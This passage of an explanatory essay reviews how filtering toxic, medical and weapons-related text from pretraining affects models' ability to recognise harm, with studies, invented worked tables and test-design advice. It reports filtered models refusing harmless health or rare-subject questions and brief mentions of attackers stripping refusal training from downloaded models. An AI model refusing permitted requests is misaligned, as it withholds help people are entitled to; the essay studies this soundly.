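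| Filter | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
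| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

The strictest threshold did the most damage, mostly on DynaHate. In round 4 of that dataset, the share of pairs the model put in the wrong order rose from 15.8% to 24.4%. On ToxiGen, the same filter worsened the model's score by less than a point.

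Another of the team's experiments makes it unlikely that these falls came from having less training text. Filtering out toxic documents at a threshold of 0.5 removed 19.3% of the Pile and lowered all four scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Filtering out code and mathematics removed 19.1%, but no score fell by more than 0.2 points. Removing only the books, 6.9% of the text, lowered the scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Books contained more toxic language than any other source, so the loss depended more on the kind of text removed than on the amount.

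The smaller differences are less reliable because Longpre and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs. They also report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, from separate comparisons, that differ by up to 1.9 points. The inverse filter's 2-point gain on Social Bias Frames almost disappears when measured against the other set, where the unfiltered model scores 93.1. The 8.6-point fall on DynaHate's fourth round is much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

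This filter did lower scores on general tests. At the strictest threshold, average performance on question-answering datasets fell by 2.7%, compared with 5.2% for toxicity detection. A developer who checked only question answering would have seen a drop but missed the larger one in toxicity detection.

The filter also reduced toxic output, which is what developers use it for. When the team had each model continue harmless openings, 25 times each, the share of openings that produced any toxic text fell from 41.8% to 19.8% at the strictest threshold. A developer who wants clean output may accept the loss in detection, but one building a moderation tool probably would not.

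### Adding toxic text instead of removing it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied the same question by adding harmful text instead of removing it. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. At each level, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice, with different seeds, on 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

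Detection of toxic text in ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. MMLU scores improved with a moderate amount of 4chan text, then stopped improving. These results appear only in a chart, and a model this small probably scores close to guessing on MMLU, so the MMLU pattern is weak evidence. The ToxiGen result is still useful because it shows that recognition of toxic text can change without a matching change in the general score.

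The team also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a small component of the network, to classify ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained on C4 alone, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

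Li and colleagues suggest that rare concepts have to share space inside a network. A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The team measures the overlap for feature i as

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it is indistinguishable from some other feature. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data started with high entanglement. As its examples became more common, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others.

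If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on filtered text may represent it along nearly the same direction as something unrelated, such as informal spelling. A detector built on that model would confuse toxic text with informally spelled text. The toy result makes this plausible, but the team did not measure entanglement in the larger models, where they measured probe accuracy.

Adding text also isn't quite the reverse of filtering. The models given more 4chan text were trained on more text overall, and an ordinary web collection contains far less abuse than a mix with 25% 4chan text. The team calls that level exaggerated and doesn't recommend it.

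Training on 10% 4chan text did make the model's toxicity easier to reduce. Without any correction, this model produced more toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The team then shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the direction associated with toxicity, a correction that works better when the model represents toxicity clearly. With the weakest version of this correction, the model trained on 4chan text scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3.

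### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured refusal instead of detection. They scored web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of these documents, and then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they trained the models briefly on school mathematics, because even harmless further training can weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

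| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All scores | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten text from scores 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why the behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model never saw harmful material and so didn't learn how to respond to it. But a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, particularly after mathematics training has weakened its tendency to refuse. The result is therefore consistent with the model having lost some ability to recognise harm, but doesn't show that it did. The 5-point difference between the two models could also be partly chance.

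The later rows don't show that raw harmful text helps either, because the rewritten documents and the dialogues teach the distinction directly. The documents explain the risks of what they describe, and the dialogues demonstrate refusal. The equivalent for a medicine filter would be to replace a page of bad advice on burns with one explaining why the advice is bad.

A model could lower its score in this table by refusing everything. To check for this, the team gave the models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The models trained with the team's full method gave helpful answers at least as often as the standard models, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

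### Recognising medicine after a medicine filter

Rathi and Radford's results look more reassuring at first. They trained probes on about 2 million labelled tokens to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. Probes on small models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse than the baseline, but the gap closed as the models grew. Probes could still distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in models trained on very little medical text.

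Next, they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chatbots to refuse health questions and answer everyday instructions normally. They repeated this training with three seeds and tested the models on new examples of both.

| Model | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the baseline's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline's rate | Almost none |
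| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than everyday instructions | Many |

The baseline must have refused at most about half of the questions, since no model can refuse more than 100% of them. The training was evidently too light to teach it to refuse consistently, and the model trained with token removal learned more from the same examples.

The result for document filtering depends partly on how the model has to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday instructions. With both forms of refusal, it had probably learned to distinguish everyday instructions from those it should refuse, but it applied the distinction badly when it had to write a sentence.

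They also tested whether the models could tell one field of medicine from another. They trained probes on 61-million-parameter models to sort papers from medRxiv, a site for unpublished medical research, into neurology and infectious disease. The token-filtered models did substantially worse than the baseline and the document-filtered model. When the probes separated either field from non-medical text, all the models did about equally well.

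Rathi and Radford tested this only on their smallest models. The gap on medical and non-medical tokens closed as models got larger, so the gap between the two fields might close as well. Sorting papers by field is also a different task from judging harm. A model that confuses neurology papers with infectious disease papers might still identify stopping insulin as dangerous, though that seems unlikely.

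### Is unfamiliar text easier to spot than harmful text?

Rathi and Radford explain the pattern by how familiar the text is to the model. A medicine-filtered model has hardly trained on medical words, so it can detect medical text by its unfamiliar words. This shortcut can't separate neurology from infectious disease, because both are unfamiliar. The shortcut doesn't work for toxic text, because insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences. A toxicity-filtered model has trained on those words, so it has to classify text by how the writer uses them.

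The differences between the filtered models fit this account. The model trained with token removal never saw the filtered words, and it learned best to refuse health questions. The model trained with loss masking saw them as context, so they were less unfamiliar, and it did no better than the baseline. The model trained with document filtering still saw many medical words in the documents that the filter kept. Medicine should therefore be least unfamiliar to that model, but it should have the best chance of telling two medical fields apart, and the results match both predictions.

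The toxicity results fit the familiarity explanation less well. If familiarity matters, a filter that removes every document containing an obscene word should make those words stand out, and detection should suffer less. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the word list kept about as much of C4 as the 0.5 threshold did (78.6% and 75.8%), and the two models scored within 0.2 points of each other on all four tests, so unfamiliar words gave no visible advantage. However, the test examples may contain few of the listed words, in which case their unfamiliarity could seldom have helped.

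The ToxiGen result also fits the explanation poorly. The strictest filter lowered the score by only 0.9 points, but a model that has to judge meaning should struggle most with ToxiGen, because its hostility is subtle and doesn't depend on unusual words. Perhaps the labelled examples taught the models most of what they needed for ToxiGen but not for DynaHate, which is harder. Testing the same models without any labelled training would help to settle this.

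A medicine-filtered model that refuses questions because they look unfamiliar may also refuse harmless ones about subjects that are rare in training text, such as medieval heraldry or the rules of an obscure card game. The everyday instructions that Rathi and Radford used as a control wouldn't reveal this, but an evaluator can test for it by adding a few hundred harmless questions on rare subjects.

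None of these studies tested whether a medicine-filtered model can tell dangerous health advice from safe advice. Rathi and Radford's results make it likely that the model can recognise both as medical, but the toxicity results give reason to doubt that it can tell which is dangerous.

### Building a held-out test

To measure the loss directly, the developer needs a test independent of the filter. If the classifier used for filtering also labels the test, the test repeats the classifier's mistakes. For example, Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to remove toxic documents and to score the models' output for toxicity. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from the models shifting to kinds of toxicity that Perspective misses. In their detection tests, they avoided this problem by using labels from other datasets.

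The test should use harm categories and sources that were not in the classifier's training data. If the developer trained the classifier on research papers and educational web pages about drugs and diseases, the test could use forum posts and leaflets about first aid and feeding children. People with medical training should label the texts without seeing the classifier's scores.

Each harmful text needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with nearly the same wording and length. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the subject alone.

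| Subject | Harmful advice | Harmless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding children | Give your six-month-old a spoonful of honey. | Give your six-year-old a spoonful of honey. |
| Burns | Put butter on a fresh burn. | Run cool water over a fresh burn. |
| Missed tablets | If you miss a tablet, take two tomorrow. | If you miss a tablet, check the leaflet. |
| Ladders | Stand the ladder on a wet table. | Stand the ladder on firm ground. |

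The ladder pair is a control. If the filtered model fails on burns but not on ladders, it has probably lost the medical knowledge needed to judge burns. If it fails on both, the filter may have damaged its general idea of danger, perhaps by removing most text containing warnings of any kind.

The test should also include warnings such as "Never put butter on a fresh burn". This sentence is harmless but contains the same words as the harmful advice, so a model that has only learned to flag mentions of butter will wrongly label it harmful.

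As a simple check for leftover clues, the developer can train a classifier on word counts alone, using some of the pairs, and test it on the rest. Both texts in a pair must go in the same set, either training or test. If the classifier scores well above 50%, the harmful texts still differ from the harmless ones in some obvious way, and the developer should rewrite them.

As with biology questions, the baseline has to score well above guessing, and the developer needs about 230 pairs to reliably detect a 10-point fall in the share of pairs that a model orders correctly.

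### Missed harms and false alarms

For a model that flags some texts and passes others, the developer should report two rates:

missed-harm rate = harmful texts passed / all harmful texts

false-alarm rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate is enough by itself, because a model can get a perfect score on one by flagging everything or on the other by flagging nothing. How much each error matters also depends on the use. For a health line that sorts messages by urgency, a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm. For a forum where people with diabetes share ordinary tips, frequent false alarms would make the moderation tool useless.

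Filtering can also change how readily a model flags text without changing how well it distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. To remove this effect, the developer can choose each model's threshold using a separate set of texts, so that both models have the same false-alarm rate, and then compare the harms they miss.

Both rates have to come from texts on the filtered topic. In this invented example, two models moderate 1,000 forum posts, 100 of them about health.

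| Posts | Baseline flags | Baseline passes | Filtered model flags | Filtered model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful health advice (50) | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless health advice (50) | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless posts on other subjects (900) | 9 | 891 | 9 | 891 |

The filtered model classifies 941 of the 1,000 posts correctly (94.1%), compared with 97.6% for the baseline. It catches 90% of the harmful posts, the same share as the baseline, and wrongly flags only 5.7% of all harmless posts. Even AUC, calculated from the flags over all 1,000 posts, falls only from 94% to 92%.

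On health posts alone, the filtered model flags 90% of the harmful advice and 90% of the harmless advice. It is right half the time, no better than guessing, while the baseline is right 85% of the time. The filtered model recognises that a post is about health but can't tell harmful advice from harmless advice. The 900 easy posts hide this failure in the overall score, just as questions on law and history hide a loss of biology knowledge in the overall MMLU score.

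Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because harmful posts are rare. A model that passed every post would catch no harmful ones but would still score 95.0%, higher than the filtered model.

The filtered model could still work for a developer who wants it to decline every health question, but on a diabetes forum it would remove nine in ten harmless tips.

### Prompts, probes and light training

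The developer can ask for the model's judgement in several ways, and the results can differ a good deal.

A zero-shot prompt gives the model no examples. It might show the advice and ask "Could this hurt someone who followed it?" The evaluator then computes

score = log p("Yes") − log p("No")

and checks whether the harmful half of each pair gets the higher score. This is close to what a user gets without further work. But a small base model may fail because it doesn't understand the task, and the wording of the question can change the result. Averaging over several wordings helps. Longpre and colleagues avoided prompts because further training suits models of that size better, though they expected the two methods to give similar results.

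A probe doesn't require the model to understand a question. It takes the activations h at the end of the text and computes

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where the evaluator fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled pairs and leaves the model unchanged. A probe can find a distinction that the model doesn't use when it answers, so a good probe score doesn't mean that the model will moderate well. It can also learn the distinction from its own labelled examples. To limit this, the evaluator can fit the probe on burns and tablets and test it on feeding children.

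The evaluator should use texts outside the final test to choose which part of the network to probe. Li and colleagues' model has 384 attention heads, and they checked each head's probe on about 1,800 texts. If all 384 probes classified texts at random, the best would still score around 53% by luck.

Light training changes the model itself. The developer trains both models on, say, 200 labelled pairs and tests them on categories that the training left out. This is the most realistic method for a moderation tool, since few developers would deploy one without any training. Too much training can hide a loss by reteaching what the filter removed. Longpre and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, about 1.3 million in all, counting repeats. The small falls on ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames may therefore understate the filter's effect, though the larger fall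 on DynaHate remained after the same training.

Using all three methods helps show what kind of loss has occurred. The table gives invented results for the share of pairs in the right order.

| Method | Baseline | Filtered model A | Filtered model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 80% | 56% | 55% |
| Probe | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| After training on 200 pairs | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| After training on 5,000 pairs | 91% | 90% | 84% |

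The two filtered models look equally bad when given only the prompt. Model A still represents the difference between harmful and harmless advice, and needs only a few examples to use it. Model B has mostly lost that distinction, and even 5,000 pairs don't fully restore it, so the developer would do better to return some of the removed warnings to the pretraining text.

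## Checking a claim that filtering cost nothing

Most people who read that a filter left general ability intact can't train control models or write 900 questions on epidemiology. They can still judge the claim by asking six questions about the developer's report, in this order:

1. What did the filter remove? Look for a definition of the topic, the share of text removed and a description of the removed documents.
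2. What is the baseline? It should be a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, not an older model or a competitor's.
3. Which tests lie near the topic? For a medicine filter, questions on hormones count and questions on law don't.
4. How many questions did those tests have, and what did the baseline score on them?
5. How large a fall could they have detected? For two models that disagree on about 30% of questions, the answer is roughly 150 / √n percentage points, where n is the number of questions. A test with 400 questions can reliably detect a fall of 7.5 points.
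6. Did the developer test harm recognition, using harmful and harmless texts on the same subject?

A missing answer isn't evidence of damage. It means that nobody outside the company can tell whether there was any.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that answers more of these questions than most reports do. They wanted to remove text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They used a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, to score every document for harmfulness, and removed those above a threshold. They checked samples of the flagged text by hand and found that it matched the harmful information they were targeting, but they don't give an error rate or the share of the corpus removed.

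The baseline is good. Each model trained on filtered text was paired with one trained on the same number of unfiltered examples. The filtered examples came from a larger pool, so new documents replaced the removed ones, rather than repeats.

They measured harmful knowledge with questions from WMDP. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points, which they describe as a 33% reduction because they compare it with the baseline's margin over guessing:

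(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33.

The filter therefore removed a third of the baseline's above-chance accuracy. This is a sensible scale, but the 33% isn't comparable to a change in MMLU measured in points. The scale also shows how little above chance the baseline scored to begin with.

Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for both scores but don't explain what it covers. It may reflect variation between repeated tests of the same models. It can't be the ordinary standard error from sampling questions, because an error that small would require about 14,000 questions, 11 times as many as WMDP has on biology.

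They also ran five tests of abilities they wanted to keep:

| Test | Measure | Reported result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science (MMLU chemistry and biology) | Accuracy | No significant drop | No very large loss near the topic |
| MMLU | Accuracy | No significant drop | No broad damage |
| Prose | Perplexity | No significant drop | No broad damage to ordinary text prediction |
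| Code | Perplexity | No significant drop | No broad damage to code prediction |
| Mathematics | Not specified | Noisy: better at some thresholds, worse at others | Little either way |

Chen and colleagues score a filtered model as 2 minus the ratio of its perplexity to the baseline's. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.02 in loss gives a score of 0.98. This score isn't comparable with keeping 98% of the baseline's margin over guessing on a multiple-choice test.

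Only the natural science test is close to the filtered topic. Chen and colleagues don't give its number of questions, but MMLU has about 760 on high-school and college chemistry and biology. A test of that size can reliably detect a drop of about 5.5 points. Whether that is sensitive enough depends on the baseline's score, which they don't give either. If the baseline scored 50%, losing a third of its margin over chance would lower the score by 8.3 points, and the test would probably have detected the drop. If it scored 33.7%, as it did on WMDP, the same proportional loss would lower the score by only 2.9 points, which takes about 2,800 questions to detect. In that case, the filter could have done as much proportional damage to school science as to harmful knowledge without causing a statistically significant drop in the test score.

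The results at other thresholds make equal damage less likely. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and saw little harm to natural science, which is better evidence than a single pair of models. They also found that filtering too aggressively mainly harms natural science, as one would expect, since it is the subject closest to the filtered material.

However, the natural science test isn't fully independent of the filter. To compare classifiers on labelled documents, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless ones by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. A version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The team then used questions from the same two sources to measure how much harmless and harmful knowledge filtering removed. The filter may therefore be better at keeping the kind of science in MMLU than, say, a discussion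 of pesticides on a farming forum.

Scores on those artificial documents were also a poor guide to a filter's effect in training. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 (0.96), but when the team added a prompted classifier as a second stage, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. A high F1 in a model report is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned.

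Chen and colleagues didn't test harm recognition. Their tests support the conclusion in their results section that filtering can improve safety "without severely compromising usefulness". In their final summary, they drop the word "severely", but the natural science test isn't precise enough to support that stronger claim.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing a CBRN filter from GPT-4o, an earlier model. The larger model scores 90.0% on MMLU and 57.6% on HealthBench, a test built from realistic conversations about health. HealthBench is reasonably close to biology, but OpenAI gives no score for a matched unfiltered model, so readers can't tell how much the filter lowered the HealthBench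 score, if at all.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make a rougher comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The gpt-oss model had about half as much biology-related pretraining data as OpenAI's o4-mini, and the two perform similarly on general tests. The team trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same mixture of training as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology. It didn't, so they concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect.

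This is mildly reassuring about benign biology, but the two models aren't a matched pair, so a difference elsewhere in training could have made up for the missing biology. Halving the text is also a small change for facts that appear in thousands of documents. And if the change barely affected the biology that OpenAI was worried about, the lack of loss in benign biology doesn't show that a filter can separate the two.

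Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, but the description includes neither the amount filtered nor a measured loss. Google doesn't want Gemma to produce certain kinds of content, including medical advice that contradicts medical consensus. If the filter removed such advice from the training text, the natural way to check for a loss would be to test the model on pairs of good and bad advice.

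Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared its Kimi K3.1 Pro model with a similar version trained without filtering measures, but gives results only on the filtered topic. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data and tasks from training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it did this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and chatbot training, and in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0% and the version without these measures scored 90.5%, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%.

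Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills. Neither news report gives coding scores for the two versions, or scores on defensive work such as finding and repairing flaws. Defensive work is the harmless skill closest to the removed topic, and Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organisations secure old software. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

Reflection AI also releases models for download. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and personal data, but leaves filtering for particular harms to future work. The report says that, in a test related to harm recognition, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A developer who filtered a topic could publish the same two figures for the filtered model and its baseline, using requests on that topic.

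Developers of biological models have published clearer comparisons. Maiwald and colleagues cite one for ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins. Filtering substantially worsened the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions about other proteins.

It is often hard to find out how much of a language model's training data the developer filtered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that model cards often omit this information, which makes precise comparisons difficult. It also lists as an open problem whether filtering one subject can have substantial unintended effects on another.

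### The dispute over how precisely a filter can cut

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientific users. He also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations for dangerous content with separate classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

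Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, replied that Wei had left out the evidence needed to judge this. He asked how the fall in dangerous ability compared with the fall in neighbouring knowledge, how carefully Anthropic had built the filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with benign ones. He also asked whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

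His counterexample was his team's own 7-billion-parameter model. A simple multi-stage filter had brought its WMDP score close to chance without notably lowering its MMLU biology score, and replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge. He took this to suggest that a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing much of its dangerous ability, though he acknowledged that multiple-choice tests have many limitations.

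The counterexample shows that a filter can be more precise than Wei's account suggests, at least in a small model, but it doesn't show how precise. The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used could easily miss a fall of several points, and their baseline model had little knowledge of advanced biology to lose. Wei was concerned with much stronger models and with scientists who need far more than school biology, but he gave no figures.

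Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's 2025 results. Anthropic's filter, which was aimed at specific harmful text, lowered WMDP accuracy by 2.9 points and did no detectable damage to science performance. Wei also described narrow filters as having small effects. The two sides disagree about what happens when a developer filters enough text to make a strong model unhelpful on the topic, and neither has published a distance curve for such a model.

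Others in the discussion raised a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from finding the missing information with a search tool or working some of it out from general science. If the developer needs other safeguards against that anyway, the filter adds less protection, and a given loss of biology knowledge is harder to justify.

### From measurements to a decision

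The developer has to set limits on acceptable loss before seeing the results, as with the margin in an equivalence test. The limits depend on who will use the model, so a biology tutor needs a tighter limit on losses in cell signalling than a coding assistant does. To judge how large a loss is, the developer can compare it with losses that users already accept for other reasons. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model scores 4.7 points below the larger one on MMLU, and people who choose it accept that so they can run it on a cheaper machine.

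Here are invented results for a medicine filter, with the limits fixed beforehand. Each interval assumes the two models disagree on 30% of the questions or pairs.

| Test | Questions or pairs | Largest acceptable fall | Observed fall | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU without medicine or biology | 12,000 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | Within the limit |
| Inheritance | 2,000 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 | Within the limit |
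| Epidemiology | 2,000 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | Undecided |
| Cell signalling | 2,000 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.0 to 10.0 | Over the limit |
| Dangerous and safe health advice | 1,000 | 5 | 12.0 | 9.2 to 14.8 | Over the limit |

The interval for epidemiology crosses the limit, so the developer needs more questions before deciding.

For cell signalling, the developer can try a narrower filter that removes articles on treating disease but keeps those on how hormones work. This will probably leave the model with more medical knowledge, so the developer also needs a target for medicine, such as a fall of at least 15 points in the medical score. Without that target, the developer could meet every limit simply by filtering nothing.

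Another option is to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. When Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at settings that reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering preserved more performance in biology. Restoring some of the removed warnings addresses the loss in health advice more directly than changing the threshold.

A developer who tries ten filters on the same questions will eventually find one that passes by luck. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on new questions before release.

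Sometimes no filter meets both the target and the limits, and the developer has to give up one of them. Removing ordinary medicine would not justify an 8-point loss in cell signalling, but keeping a model from helping with a biological weapon might. The case for accepting the loss is stronger when people can download the model, since they can remove its refusal training and run it without screening. A company that hosts its own model can leave the knowledge in and screen conversations instead, as Wei preferred.

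The developer can also give different users different models. O'Brien suggested releasing a filtered model to the public and training a copy of it on the removed text for registered users such as biologists. The public model would still be worse at cell signalling, but the people who most need that knowledge could use the other model.

How much loss to accept also depends on how long the protection lasts. In a later note, O'Brien (2026) worried that his paper had been too optimistic about filtering, because attackers can train a downloaded model on the missing material or paste it into a prompt. He also called Moonshot's results on its own tests weak. If attackers can easily restore the dangerous knowledge while ordinary biology students keep using the filtered model as it is, most of the loss falls on the students.
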